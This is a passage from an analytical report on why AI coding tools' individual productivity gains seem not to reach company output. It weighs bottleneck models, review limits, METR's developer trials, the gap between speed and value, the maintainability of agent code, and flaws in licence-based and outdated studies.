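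If θ = 0.5 and σ = 0.25, then ρ = −3. When code doubles, A^ρ is 2^(−3), or 0.125. The formula then gives (0.5 × 0.125 + 0.5)^(−1/3), or about 1.21, so twice as much code produces 21% more output at the next stage. Using 1.21 as A gives about 1.09, so the stage after that produces only 9% more.

With unlimited code, A^ρ shrinks to zero and the formula gives 0.5^(−1/3), or about 1.26, so the next stage cannot gain more than about 26%. When σ is exactly 1, the formula reduces to A^θ, and the gain has no upper limit.

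| Increase in code | Next stage, σ = 0.25 | Stage after, σ = 0.25 | Next stage, σ = 1 | Stage after, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 21% | 9% | 41% | 19% |
| 10 times | 26% | 10% | 216% | 78% |
| Unlimited | 26% | 10% | no limit | no limit |

When σ is 0.25, the first doubling of code achieves most of the increase in the next stage's output that extra code can produce. A 1% increase in code raises that output by 0.5% before the doubling but by only about 0.11% after it, because effort at the next stage has become the scarce input.

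The value of 0.5 for θ is only an illustration. Demirer and colleagues fitted the model to their results for autocomplete and got a θ of about 0.75 and a σ of about 0.25. With those values, doubling the lines of code raises releases by about 8%, and unlimited code raises them by about 9%. A company that doubled its code with autocomplete would already have nearly all the extra releases that faster coding alone could give it. This is the best argument that better tools of the same kind won't close the gap.

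### Tools that start closer to the release

A gain shrinks less when it passes through fewer stages. Autocomplete's gains start five stages before release, while the pull requests that autonomous agents produce are two stages before it. In the example with θ at 0.5 and σ at 0.25, doubling the lines of code raises releases by about 1%, while doubling the pull requests raises them by about 9%. Even a 20% increase in pull requests raises releases by nearly 4%, more than an unlimited supply of code would.

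An agent's pull requests still need review, however, and Demirer and colleagues assume that AI output is worthless until a person has checked it. Suppose a team has ten hours a week for review and each pull request takes half an hour. The team can merge 20 a week, whether its agents write 30 or 300. If the agents' work becomes reliable enough to check in 15 minutes, the team can merge 40. Once review is the bottleneck, a more capable model helps only if its work needs less checking, and a model whose work needed none would remove the bottleneck.

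The model also implies large gains for companies that are short of code. A start-up with a long list of agreed features and one overworked programmer might have a θ of 0.9. Doubling its code would then raise the next stage's output by 68%. The effect of coding tools should therefore vary widely between companies.

One weakness of the formula is that it assumes more code means more work done. If agents write longer code for the same repairs, the gain will shrink at later stages even if no one there is short of time. A shrinking gain alone is therefore weak evidence of a bottleneck.

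### When people move to the bottleneck

The more serious weakness is the assumption that effort at later stages stays the same. Suppose three members of a ten-person team write code, the other seven do everything else, and each release needs both kinds of work in fixed proportions. If coding becomes instant and the three coders sit idle, the team releases nothing extra. If they can do the other work as well as their colleagues, ten people now do what seven did, and output rises by 43%. Amdahl's law gave the same figure for a programmer who codes 30% of the time, because it assumes that people put the time they save to equally good use.

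Demirer and colleagues call the assumption of fixed effort a significant simplification. They expect programmers to shift their time in practice, but there is no simple formula for the best way to divide it. With θ at 0.5, σ at 0.25 and effort fixed, unlimited code raises the next stage's output by 26%. If the company also moves enough people to that stage to double the effort there, output rises to about two and a half times its original level. Much of the severity of the earlier results therefore comes from assuming that people stay where they are, not just from the low elasticity.

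Companies can presumably move some spare programmers to other stages. In an interview for Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer recommends smaller teams, with the spare people retrained to merge, release and maintain software. This is advice, and doesn't show how many companies have followed it. A programmer can learn to review a colleague's code fairly quickly, but may not know what customers want or whether a change to the payment system is legal. Some delays also have nothing to do with staffing, such as the time customers take to try a new product. And the gain comes only once, because the company eventually runs out of spare programmers to move.

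Companies can also remove some of the checks. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a company that can let AI carry out several consecutive steps, with a person checking only the final result. Suppose a job has three steps that each take two hours by hand. A check takes an hour, whether it covers one step or all three, and the AI tries again after every failure. This example ignores the time the AI takes.

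If the AI succeeds at each step 40% of the time, the quickest option is to do the whole job by hand, which takes six hours. At 50%, no arrangement takes less than six hours, so the improvement saves no time. At 90%, the AI gets all three steps right 73% of the time, and the job takes about 1.4 hours of checking on average. A company could therefore see no benefit from several generations of better models, then save three-quarters of its staff's time on the job with the next one.

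Demirer, Horton and colleagues found some support for this in data on how people use Anthropic's AI models across occupations. The steps people give to AI tend to be adjacent, and AI does less of the work in jobs where the steps that suit it are scattered. The researchers had to use a GPT model to put each occupation's steps in order, and the data show where people use AI, not how much more they produce. Still, the theory challenges any claim that bottlenecks are permanent. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) goes further and shows that an economy with weak links can eventually automate every task, provided machines keep improving without limit at all of them.

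### Where the two explanations part

The delay and bottleneck explanations overlap, because the reorganisation that companies put off might relieve their bottlenecks. Supporters of the bottleneck explanation can agree that change takes years, but they expect productivity to rise in that time only if something changes at the slow stages.

| What happens | If delay is the main cause | If bottlenecks are the main cause |
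|---|---|---|
| A company keeps the same tools for longer | Gains grow as staff learn and procedures change | Gains stay flat unless the slow stages change |
| Tools improve only at writing code | Gains still depend mostly on how far the company has adapted | Releases barely change and unreviewed work piles up |
| AI or extra staff speed up review and release | Gains follow a costly period of adjustment | Gains come quickly, then stop at the next bottleneck |

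Demirer and colleagues followed developers who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release. The tool's effect on their commits fell after an initial burst and then levelled off, even as they gained experience. It rose sharply only after Anthropic released a better model, Opus 4.5, in November 2025. For developers who adopted autocomplete in mid-2022, when the model behind it did not change for months, the gain did not grow.

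This evidence counts against the idea that individual programmers mainly need more practice. It is much less informative about companies, because it covers less than a year and counts commits, which programmers can increase without anyone else changing how they work. Testing whether companies' gains grow with time would require tracking their output for about as long as computers took to raise productivity.

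## The case that the gains are overrated

Some researchers doubt that coding tools make programmers much more productive. The delay and bottleneck explanations both assume this gain and describe what stops it from reaching the company. If a tool saves less time than its users believe, or saves it on work of little value, the company has less to gain.

### Early trials of autocomplete

Much of the early optimism came from one experiment. For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) hired 95 freelance programmers in May and June 2022, just before Copilot's general launch. Each had to write a simple HTTP server, a program that answers requests for web pages. Forty-five of them, chosen at random, got Copilot. The researchers timed each programmer until their code passed all twelve automatic tests, and paid more for faster work, from $20 to $160.

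The 35 people in each group who finished took an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 minutes without it, a reduction of 55.8%, with a 95% interval from 21% to 89%. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot, but random assignment and automatic scoring left them little room to influence the result. The choice of task is a bigger concern, because it was small and self-contained, and Copilot had probably learned from many similar programs. Peng and colleagues also didn't examine the quality of the code. In a later trial, reported in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave programmers at Google a set task in a company setting and found that those with AI were about 21% faster.

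*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) studied programmers doing their normal jobs. Between September 2022 and December 2023, Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer each gave Copilot to randomly chosen programmers before the rest. Across 4,867 programmers, using Copilot raised the number of pull requests completed each week by 26%.

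| Company | Effect on weekly pull requests | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | +27% | +2% to +53% |
| Accenture | +18% | −19% to +55% |
| Electronics manufacturer | +54% | −30% to +138% |
| Combined | +26% | +6% to +46% |

Only Microsoft's result is clearly different from zero. (The figures for Microsoft and Accenture are higher than those Bhati collected, which apparently come from an earlier analysis of the same trials.) Accenture abandoned another trial when it laid off 42% of the participants, and including the remaining data from that trial lowers the combined estimate to 21%. The estimates also describe only programmers who used the tool. About 30–40% never tried it, so the average gain across everyone with access was smaller.

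Programmers can raise their count of pull requests without getting more done if they split the same work into smaller pieces. Cui and colleagues reply that each company has its own customs about the size of a pull request, and that these customs change slowly. Their evidence on quality is mixed. Reviewers at Microsoft approved a larger share of the pull requests, but at Accenture, programmers tried to compile their code 92% more often and the success rate fell by 17%, possibly because they were accepting suggestions and then testing whether the code worked.

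### METR's trial of early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run by METR. Programmers first listed real tasks in their own projects. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI allowed, and compared how long the tasks took. With this design, smaller pull requests or longer code could not make AI look better.

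The 16 participants knew their projects very well, having contributed for five years and made 1,500 commits on average. The projects were about ten years old, averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for new work. Participants completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, and METR paid them $150 an hour. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with autocomplete, chat and an early interactive agent, usually with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

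The tasks took 19% longer on average when AI was allowed. METR (2026), a later update, gave the 95% interval as 2% to 39% longer. The programmers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts also expected AI to save time, with 34 economists predicting a 39% saving and 54 machine-learning specialists predicting 38%.

Screen recordings show that with AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share instructing the AI, waiting for it and checking its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. One programmer spent at least an hour on an attempt with AI, then threw the code away and did the task by hand.

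Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five:

- The programmers expected too much of AI and so used it when it didn't help.
- They already knew their projects well, which left less for AI to add.
- The projects were large and complicated.
- The AI's output was unreliable.
- The AI lacked unwritten knowledge, such as why a strange-looking line had to stay for the sake of older versions.

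The researchers found little sign that cheating, outdated models or errors in the reported times explained the slowdown. On the tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 25% measured by recording length and 24% measured by the programmers' own reports.

The trial had only 16 participants and an unusual setting. Becker and colleagues warn that it doesn't show AI slows most programmers, and they think large gains are possible in small new projects or unfamiliar code. Practice might matter too, but there is little evidence. The one participant recorded as having more than 50 hours' experience with Cursor seemed to gain about 25%. A second participant, who had been slower with AI, later reported having had over 100 hours' experience all along. Counting both, the gain was roughly zero.

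The trial is a poor guide to the tools of late 2026. It ended in June 2025, when autonomous agents were just becoming available, and the best models' time horizons are now about thirty times as long. METR's repeat of the trial in late 2025 suggested a speed-up, but the estimate is unreliable because too many keen AI users did not take part.

Better test scores can also overstate how much of a programmer's work an agent has finished. In 2025, autonomous agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often get the main function working in some of the trial's projects, but they left out documentation or tests. In March 2026, METR's *Notes* reported that maintainers, who decide what enters a project, would reject roughly half of recent agents' pull requests that had passed a standard benchmark's tests. The agents didn't get the feedback a human contributor normally would, so some of the rejected work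 might have needed only small repairs.

### Why users' estimates are weak evidence

METR's finding that developers misjudged AI's effect on their speed has held up better than its finding about the effect itself. After many hours of working with AI, participants lowered their average estimate of the speedup only from 24% to 20%. They could predict fairly well which tasks would take longest, so their mistake was about AI rather than about judging time in general.

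In Peng and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, participants who used Copilot underestimated the gain, putting it at 35% on average when the measured figure was 55.8%. Programmers without Copilot, who had only watched a one-minute demonstration, also estimated 35% on average. In both experiments, people who had used the tool gave much the same estimate as people who were still guessing. User surveys may therefore reflect a tool's reputation as much as its effect.

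Programmers may also mistake ease for speed. Some of METR's participants said that working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial, so they probably got some benefit that task times don't measure. Employers might benefit too if programmers are less tired or less likely to leave, but making the work easier doesn't in itself produce more software.

### Speed gains and value gains

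Even a programmer who measures time perfectly can overstate the benefit, because a tool changes which tasks are worth doing. METR (2026) illustrates this with an engineer who writes documents and pull requests. In one version of the example, AI makes pull requests five times as fast to write and has no effect on documents. The engineer spends half the time on each, before and after. Over an eight-hour day, that gives:

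| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hours per document | 1 | 1 |
| Hours per pull request | 5 | 1 |
| Documents a day | 4 | 4 |
| Pull requests a day | 0.8 | 4 |
| Value of the day's work | 1.8 | 4 |

METR takes the value of the work to be √(documents × pull requests), so extra pull requests are worth less and less unless the number of documents also rises. Three different measures of the gain are all correct:

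- **Old tasks:** the day's work from before AI would now take 4.8 hours instead of 8, so the engineer is 1.67 times as fast.
- **New tasks:** today's work would have taken 24 hours without AI, so the engineer is three times as fast.
- **Value:** the day's work is worth 2.24 times as much as before.

Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, set out the general rule:

gain on old tasks ≤ gain in value ≤ gain on new tasks

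Time savings measured on the tasks people did before AI leave out the benefit of switching to work that AI has made faster. Measuring the tasks they do now exaggerates the benefit, because it counts the full time that optional extras would have taken without AI, even if nobody would have spent that time on them. Both claims depend on people knowing how much AI speeds up each task and choosing their work accordingly. They may not hold if people are as wrong as METR's participants were.

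Speed gains can greatly exaggerate gains in value. Suppose an academic spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and the other 36 hours of work are no faster. Without AI, the same work would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours, or 3.9 times as long. But if the website was worth only as much as what the academic would otherwise have done in those four hours, the week's work is worth no more than before. METR calls this kind of work a "Cadillac task", one that people take on only because AI has made it quick.

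An estimate for the whole economy may contain a similar error. Tamkin and McCrory calculated in 2025 that the Claude chatbot raises productivity by about 17%. They found that people regularly used it for 11% of work tasks, weighted by pay, and that it cut the time those tasks took by 80%. METR thinks the result is probably too high, because people bring Claude the particular jobs it does best. Someone who drafts a memo five times as fast with Claude wouldn't necessarily speed up the rest of their paperwork as much.

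Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 129 academics and doctoral students, how much AI had increased the speed and the value of their work. The median reported gain was 3x in speed but between 1.4x and 2x in value, depending on the wording of the question. One question about value asked how long equally valuable work would have taken without AI, and another asked how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would need to hire as a replacement. Respondents estimated that their value gain had been 1.3x in March 2025 and expected it to reach 2.5x by March 2027.

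The sample wasn't representative. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and those who did may have had unusually strong views about AI. METR's own employees reported the smallest value gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial, or because AI helps less with their work.

METR also looked closely at the seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could find public work from only two of them, and concluded that both claims were too high. Two others described results that didn't match METR's sense of what agents could do. One did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this was better described as a gain in speed or quantity than in value. It had too little information to judge the remaining two.

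Seven extreme answers don't discredit the median. Respondents' typical answers were fairly consistent across the questions, and the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month, although METR considers that weak evidence. Some new tasks are also important. A researcher might use AI to run an experiment that would once have taken too long, and asking about speed would miss much of that experiment's value. METR had expected a larger gap between speed and value than it found.

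### More code for the same function

Counting lines of code can exaggerate a productivity gain even when the tasks stay the same. In *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026), programs that people wrote with AI averaged 75 lines, compared with 46 without it. The longer programs were more likely to run and did more, so some of the extra code was useful, but they scored lower on an index of how easy code is to maintain. METR's early-2025 trial also found 47% more code for the same amount of expected work when AI was allowed, though that difference could have been due to chance.

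The problem may grow as agents build on their own work. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on code quality, describes an experiment in which agents repeatedly extended programs they had written. In most runs the code became wordier and worse structured. Asking for good-quality code made the initial code better but did not slow the decline. According to the review, training may be partly responsible because some common methods reward longer answers, though nobody has tested that explanation directly on code.

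Longer code weakens Demirer and colleagues' estimate for lines of code much more than their estimate for releases. The extra lines may also be tests or error handling that a hurried programmer would have skipped, and counting lines does not separate these from padding.

### The cost of upkeep

A tool that speeds up the writing of code can still lose money if the code costs more to maintain. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) cites an analysis in which maintenance makes up around 70% of the total cost of software. Suppose a feature costs 30 to write and 70 to maintain. A tool that halves the writing cost saves 15, but that saving disappears if the maintenance cost rises by just over a fifth.

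Those maintenance costs come after the saving, so a study that follows a company for only a year would overstate the gain. According to the J-curve, studies of the early years would understate it, because companies are then building skills and procedures that nobody records. Which error is larger depends on how much harder the new code is to maintain.

*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) compared open-source projects that began accepting agents' pull requests, mostly in spring and summer 2025, with similar projects that had not. It measured complexity, a score for how hard code is to follow, and counted warnings from software that checks for likely problems without running the code.

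| Change after adopting agents | No earlier AI editor | AI code editor already in use |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +36% | +3% |
| Lines added | +77% | −6% |
| Warnings | +18% | +19% |
| Complexity | +35% | +43% |

Projects that already used an AI code editor before adopting agents seem to have fared worse than the others, with more complex code and almost no extra output. But there were only 117 of them, and the 95% interval for the change in their commits runs from a fall of about 14% to a rise of about 23%. Their code was also unusually complex two months before they adopted agents, so something else may have caused part of the increase in complexity. The rise in warnings in this group could be due to chance.

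It is also unclear how much these scores matter in practice. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested maintainability directly. They removed working code from real projects and had an agent rewrite it. Agents then tried to make a further change, starting from either the agent's version or the human original. Both versions passed the same tests, so any difference in the results had to come from how easy they were to build on.

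Across four AI models and four sets of tasks, agents usually did worse when building on agent code. The largest drop was from 45% of tasks solved to 32%, although agents did as well or better in four of the sixteen comparisons. Changes in how the code checked its inputs or handled errors predicted failure better than standard measures such as complexity, which mostly failed to explain the difference. A rise in complexity may therefore matter less than it appears, and some of the damage doesn't show up in the usual measures. The experiment included no human maintainers, who might cope with agents' code better or worse than agents do.

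*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 302,600 commits by five coding assistants in real projects and found that 7.5% to 14.8% of commits, depending on the assistant, introduced at least one problem. Nearly 90% of the problems were "code smells", patterns that make software harder to maintain without necessarily breaking it. About 23% of the problems were still in the latest version of the code. The study covered only AI commits, so it doesn't show whether people would have introduced fewer problems.

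*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review, cites more worrying data from Faros AI, a company that tracks engineering teams. Across 22,000 developers, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request grew several times faster than individual output. This trend cannot show how much of the increase in bugs and incidents AI caused.

If agents' code were much worse than human code, programmers should have to rework it sooner. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) found that programmers replaced agents' lines about as often as human ones, but changed agents' lines to fix faults about 49% more often. Rahman and colleagues showed that the difference in fixes depends on how researchers decide which changes are fixes. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada and colleagues, 2026) found that files created by AI needed changing less often than human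 ones, perhaps because they were better or because people rarely used them.

Rahman and colleagues tracked how long 854,139 lines of code lasted before being changed, and analyzed the data under 88 combinations of reasonable research choices. Code from agents that people supervised, mostly Copilot, tended to last longer than human code. For Devin, an autonomous agent, the result depended on the statistical method. When each line counted as independent evidence, 15 of 22 analyses across projects showed that programmers changed Devin's code sooner than human code. Only 3 did after allowing for lines in the same project often changing together. The research on rework therefore gives little support to the idea that upkeep has already cancelled the gains, though most of it follows open-source code for a year or less.

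A problem that develops more slowly is that programmers lose their understanding of the code. Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, interviewed 20 people who build coding agents and surveyed 80 more. They describe "comprehension debt", which builds up when code enters a system faster than its programmers can understand it. Some interviewees thought programmers could get around this by keeping the specifications and tests and having AI rebuild the software when needed. If that works, code that is hard to maintain will matter much less, but people will still need to understand what the software should do.

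### How much would be left

A gain can be much smaller than users believe and still be large. METR's participants in early 2025 thought AI made them 1.25 times as fast, but they were 0.84 times as fast, so their estimate was about 1.5 times the true figure. If respondents to the 2026 survey overstated their value gains by the same factor, the true medians would be between 0.94 and 1.34 times the value of their work without AI. The error could easily have changed along with the tools, but this range shows how uncertain the gain is. AI could be making people slightly less productive, or it could be adding about a third to the value of their work, which few workplace technologies have done.

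Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argued in July 2026 that the gain for individual researchers at Anthropic was plausibly more than double. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. A large rise in code can mean a smaller but still substantial gain. In the example of the engineer who writes documents and pull requests, eight times as many pull requests with the same number of documents would multiply value by √8, or about 2.8. If each change now needs twice as much code, there are only four times as many changes, and value doubles. If each needs four times as much code, value rises to only 1.4 times its earlier level. Anthropic is a heavy user of AI with unusual access to new models, so a similar calculation for most companies would start from a much smaller increase in code.

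If the gap exists mainly because the gains are overrated, trials that fix the tasks in advance and check the quality of the results should find small gains even for individual programmers using current tools. Companies would then see little improvement from waiting longer or speeding up review. Large gains in such trials would mean that most of the gap has another cause.

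## The case that the data understate the effect

Companies may already be gaining more from coding tools than researchers have detected. If so, a better study of the same companies in the same months would find larger effects, even if the companies had not yet reorganised or sped up code review. People can make this argument about any disappointing figure, so its strength depends on which specific errors its supporters can identify and how large those errors are likely to be.

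### Programmers who won't work without AI

A trial of AI tools needs people willing to do some of their work without the tools, and by late 2025 such people had become hard to recruit. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's repeat of its trial of experienced open-source programmers.

METR began the repeat trial in August 2025. Its data cover 57 programmers, with a median of ten years' experience, and more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. Ten of the programmers had taken part in the first trial. METR recruited the other 47 from a wider range of projects, including some smaller and newer ones. As before, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task.

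When the returning programmers could use AI, their tasks took 18% less time, with a 95% interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new programmers' tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result is clearly different from zero. In early 2025, tasks had taken 19% longer with AI, so the change is in the direction expected from better tools. But only ten of the original sixteen programmers came back, and they may differ from the six who didn't.

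METR (2026) does not trust either estimate. A growing share of programmers said they would not want to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour on tasks of their own choosing. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided any issue that would take 20 hours by hand but two with AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

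A trial can miss most of the time AI saves if programmers withhold even a few tasks from it. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks. Eight take five hours each by hand, and AI reduces that time by 4%. The other two take 20 hours each by hand and two hours each with AI. If the programmer submits only the first eight, the trial measures a saving of 4%. Across all ten, AI cuts the work from 80 hours to about 42, a saving of 47%.

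That example is extreme because the two withheld tasks make up half the hours. METR thinks the problem affected only a minority of programmers and tasks. If a fifth of the work was missing, and AI would have halved the time that missing work took, the true saving would be about 13% for the new programmers and 24% for the returning ones.

METR calls its result a likely lower bound because the programmers missing from the study were the most optimistic about AI, and the missing tasks were those on which people expected it to save the most time. This assumes that people's expectations are roughly right. In the first trial, programmers expected a large saving and got a slowdown. They have had more practice since, and it is hard to mistake a two-hour task for a 20-hour one, but nobody measured how much time AI would have saved on the missing tasks.

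The 20-hour task may also be one that nobody would have done by hand, in which case the gain could be worth much less than 18 hours of a programmer's time.

Several smaller problems also affected the estimate:

- **Several agents at once:** Some programmers worked on an unrelated task while an agent ran, and found it hard to report how long each task had taken. If an agent runs for 40 minutes and the programmer spends ten minutes instructing and checking it, the task has cost ten minutes of human work. A programmer who reports 50 minutes makes AI look much slower than it was.
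- **Unfinished tasks:** Some programmers were less likely to finish a task if the lottery ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they gave up on the longest ones, the remaining tasks done by hand would look too quick.
- **Different results:** Some programmers said the quality of the code, or the number of tests and documents they wrote, depended on whether they had used AI. This could bias the result in either direction.

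Partly because of conversations with participants, METR believes AI was speeding programmers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. It treats the trial as only very weak evidence of how much more. METR considered instead assigning each person to work either with or without AI for the whole study. This would prevent participants from withholding selected tasks, but even more people would refuse to join.

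### Licences, use and comparison companies

Studies of whole companies rarely observe who uses the tools, so many count licences instead. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, followed 5,425 large companies that were customers of GitHub Enterprise, a service for coordinating software development. The average company had about 8,300 workers, roughly 1,000 of them in technical jobs. They counted a company as an adopter from the first month it had at least one Copilot seat, so a company that bought one seat to try the tool counted the same as one that bought a thousand.

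Other researchers use similar definitions. Chen and Stratton, economists at Harvard, date adoption from the day a company starts using a business licence for Copilot or the code editor Cursor. A study by LinkedIn and GitHub researchers, described in Probabl's *How AI coding assistants are reshaping enterprise demand for skills*, also used Copilot licences to identify adopters at about 26,000 companies.

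Averaging an AI coding tool's effect over everyone with a licence underestimates what it does for the people who use it, because licences can go unused for months. In the trials of Cui and colleagues, 30–40% of the programmers with access to Copilot never tried it. The average is still the right figure for a company deciding whether to buy more licences.

A second error arises if engineers at the comparison companies also use AI. Suppose a tool raises its users' output by 40%. At a company that adopts it, half the engineers use it, so average output rises by 20%. The comparison company has no licence, but a quarter of its engineers use the tool through private accounts, so average output there rises by 10%. A researcher who compares the two companies would find that the adopter's engineers produce only about 9% more (1.20/1.10), although the tool raised their output by 20%.

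More generally, the measured gain is

(1 + u_A × g) / (1 + u_C × g) − 1

where g is the gain for each user, and u_A and u_C are the shares of engineers who use the tool at the adopting company and the comparison company. With g at 40%:

| Users at adopting company | Users at comparison company | True average gain at adopting company | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 25% | 20% | 9% |
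| 80% | 60% | 32% | 6% |
| 90% | 90% | 36% | 0% |

As the tool spreads through both companies, the measured gain falls, even though both produce more than before. Comparing companies works best when a technology is new and rare, and can fail completely once nearly every company has it.

The comparison companies in Raymond and Dillon's study had plenty of access to AI. By June 2025, 62% of the sample had bought Copilot. Amazon was selling a competing tool, CodeWhisperer, and engineers anywhere could paste code into a chatbot.

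Raymond and Dillon correct for part of this. GitHub had set the dates of its customers' contract reviews before it launched Copilot for companies in January 2023, and each review was a chance to sell it. Companies with early reviews therefore tended to get Copilot sooner, for reasons unrelated to how their business was doing. A review raised the share of companies with Copilot a year later by 19.3 percentage points. Raymond and Dillon use the review date as an instrumental variable, much as McElheran and colleagues used a lack of AI expertise, and divide any later difference in outcomes by 0.193, which makes it about five times as large.

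The division also increases the uncertainty. The 95% interval for the study's main result, a fall in technical hiring, runs from 3% to 65%. The correction works only for Copilot seats and can't account for CodeWhisperer, private accounts or unused seats.

Demirer and colleagues deal with private use by taking their comparison programmers from a year earlier. This works well for autocomplete, because the comparison year is 2021, before Copilot's launch. But the comparison group for programmers who adopted agents in 2025 comes from 2024, when many people already had autocomplete or a chatbot. The estimate for agents is therefore closer to a gain over those tools than to a gain over no AI. This method can also overstate the effect, because anything else that raised programmers' activity between the two years will look like an effect of the tool.

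Researchers who have records of actual use don't have to guess it from licences. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) uses such records from a software company that set out to double the output of its several hundred engineers. The company set no limits on seats or spending for its AI tools, and the records show how many engineers used them each month. Unused licences at other companies don't affect the results of a single-company study, but those results may not apply to other companies.

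### Data older than the tools

Even a study with perfect records of AI tool use can be out of date by the time it is published. Anthropic released its research preview of Claude Code in February 2025. GitHub announced Copilot's autonomous agent that May, and *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) reports that it became generally available only in September. Anthropic released Opus 4.5, which sharply raised commits among Claude Code users, in late November.

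The table below shows roughly how many months of each study's data fall after three of these releases. Two of the studies need introducing. WICPA's *Research suggests jobs may be safer at companies that embrace AI* (2026) describes a study of spending on AI of all kinds at nearly 22,000 US companies. Jellyfish, a company that sells software for tracking engineering teams, compared the activity of 200,000 engineers at more than 700 companies for *Are AI coding tools making companies more productive?*

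| Study | Data cover | Months after Claude Code preview | Months after Copilot's autonomous agent | Months after Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | September 2022 – December 2023 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LinkedIn and GitHub study, in Probabl | 2018 – 2024 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Raymond and Dillon | January 2021 – June 2025 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Demirer and colleagues, agents only | February – December 2025 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
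| AI spending study, in WICPA | January 2021 – February 2026 | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| Jellyfish | November 2025 – January 2026 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* | 2024 – at least February 2026 | 12 or more | 9 or more | 3 or more |

These counts overstate how much we can learn about agents from the studies, because people took time to adopt agents. Adoption of Claude Code rose sharply only around the release of a better model, Opus 4, in late May 2025. Raymond and Dillon's data include only one full month after that, and they describe their results as early effects from 2023 and 2024, so their study is mainly about autocomplete and chat.

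The most recent data, from Jellyfish, cover only 13 weeks, all after agents had arrived, so they can't show how the same teams performed before. If teams that use AI more also merge more pull requests, they may simply be busier.

Demirer and colleagues give the best indication of how much old data might miss. They estimate that autocomplete alone raised releases by 10%, and all three generations of tools together by 30%. A study limited to autocomplete would therefore have missed about two-thirds of the later effect. Their own data end in December 2025, and the models have improved a great deal since. At the average pace implied by Kinniment and colleagues' latest figures, time horizons grew about sevenfold in the following eleven months.

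A sevenfold rise in time horizon need not raise a company's output by much. If review is the bottleneck, a study with newer data would find more unreviewed code and about the same number of releases. Research on a fast-changing technology will also always lag behind it, so any small effect can be explained away as the result of old data. If old data do understate the effect, studies of companies that use the same measure of output should find larger effects as their data become more recent. Demirer and colleagues found this pattern in individual programmers' releases, but they did not measure the output of companies.

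### Harder work and better work

A count of pull requests gives a corrected spelling mistake the same weight as a new payment system. If AI lets a team attempt harder problems, the team could still merge 20 pull requests a week, as it did before, and the count would show no gain. The same could happen if programmers use the time they save to test their work more thoroughly.

Jellyfish suggests that one reason companies see faster coding without a matching rise in new features is that engineers may be putting the saved time into tests, careful review, fixing old bugs and more complex work. It also reports that pull requests written with AI contain 18% more code on average, some of which could be extra tests or documentation. The company has a commercial interest in telling customers that they need better software to measure AI's benefits.

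The research that Jellyfish was discussing offers little support for this idea. Chen and Stratton used Jellyfish's data on 100,000 engineers at 500 companies, and in a preliminary version of their paper they found no shift towards higher-value work. They compared how each engineer's tasks were divided among categories before and after the company adopted AI. This method could miss engineers who took on harder problems within the same category, but it should have detected a large move from routine repairs to new features.

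Demirer and colleagues counted releases only in public projects, but most companies' software is private, and some of it never reaches a customer. If a retailer's programmers use an agent to build a better stock-control system, the retailer may gain a good deal without issuing a public release.

The same study also leaves out most new publishers. To calculate a percentage change, the researchers divide by a programmer's average number of releases in the eleven weeks before adoption, so they drop anyone who released nothing in those weeks. For Copilot's autonomous agent, the analysis of commits includes about 57,400 adopters, but the analysis of releases includes only 7,300. A programmer who publishes a first app with an agent's help isn't part of the 30% estimate. These extra apps may not add much, though, since Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in online stores but no increase in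 how much people used them.

Giving everyone the same task and scoring their work is one way to keep changes in difficulty and quality from distorting a study's findings. METR did this in its November 2026 pilot, which compared Fable 5 with the older Opus 4.6. Participants had to speed up a fine-tuning script, which trains an existing AI model further.

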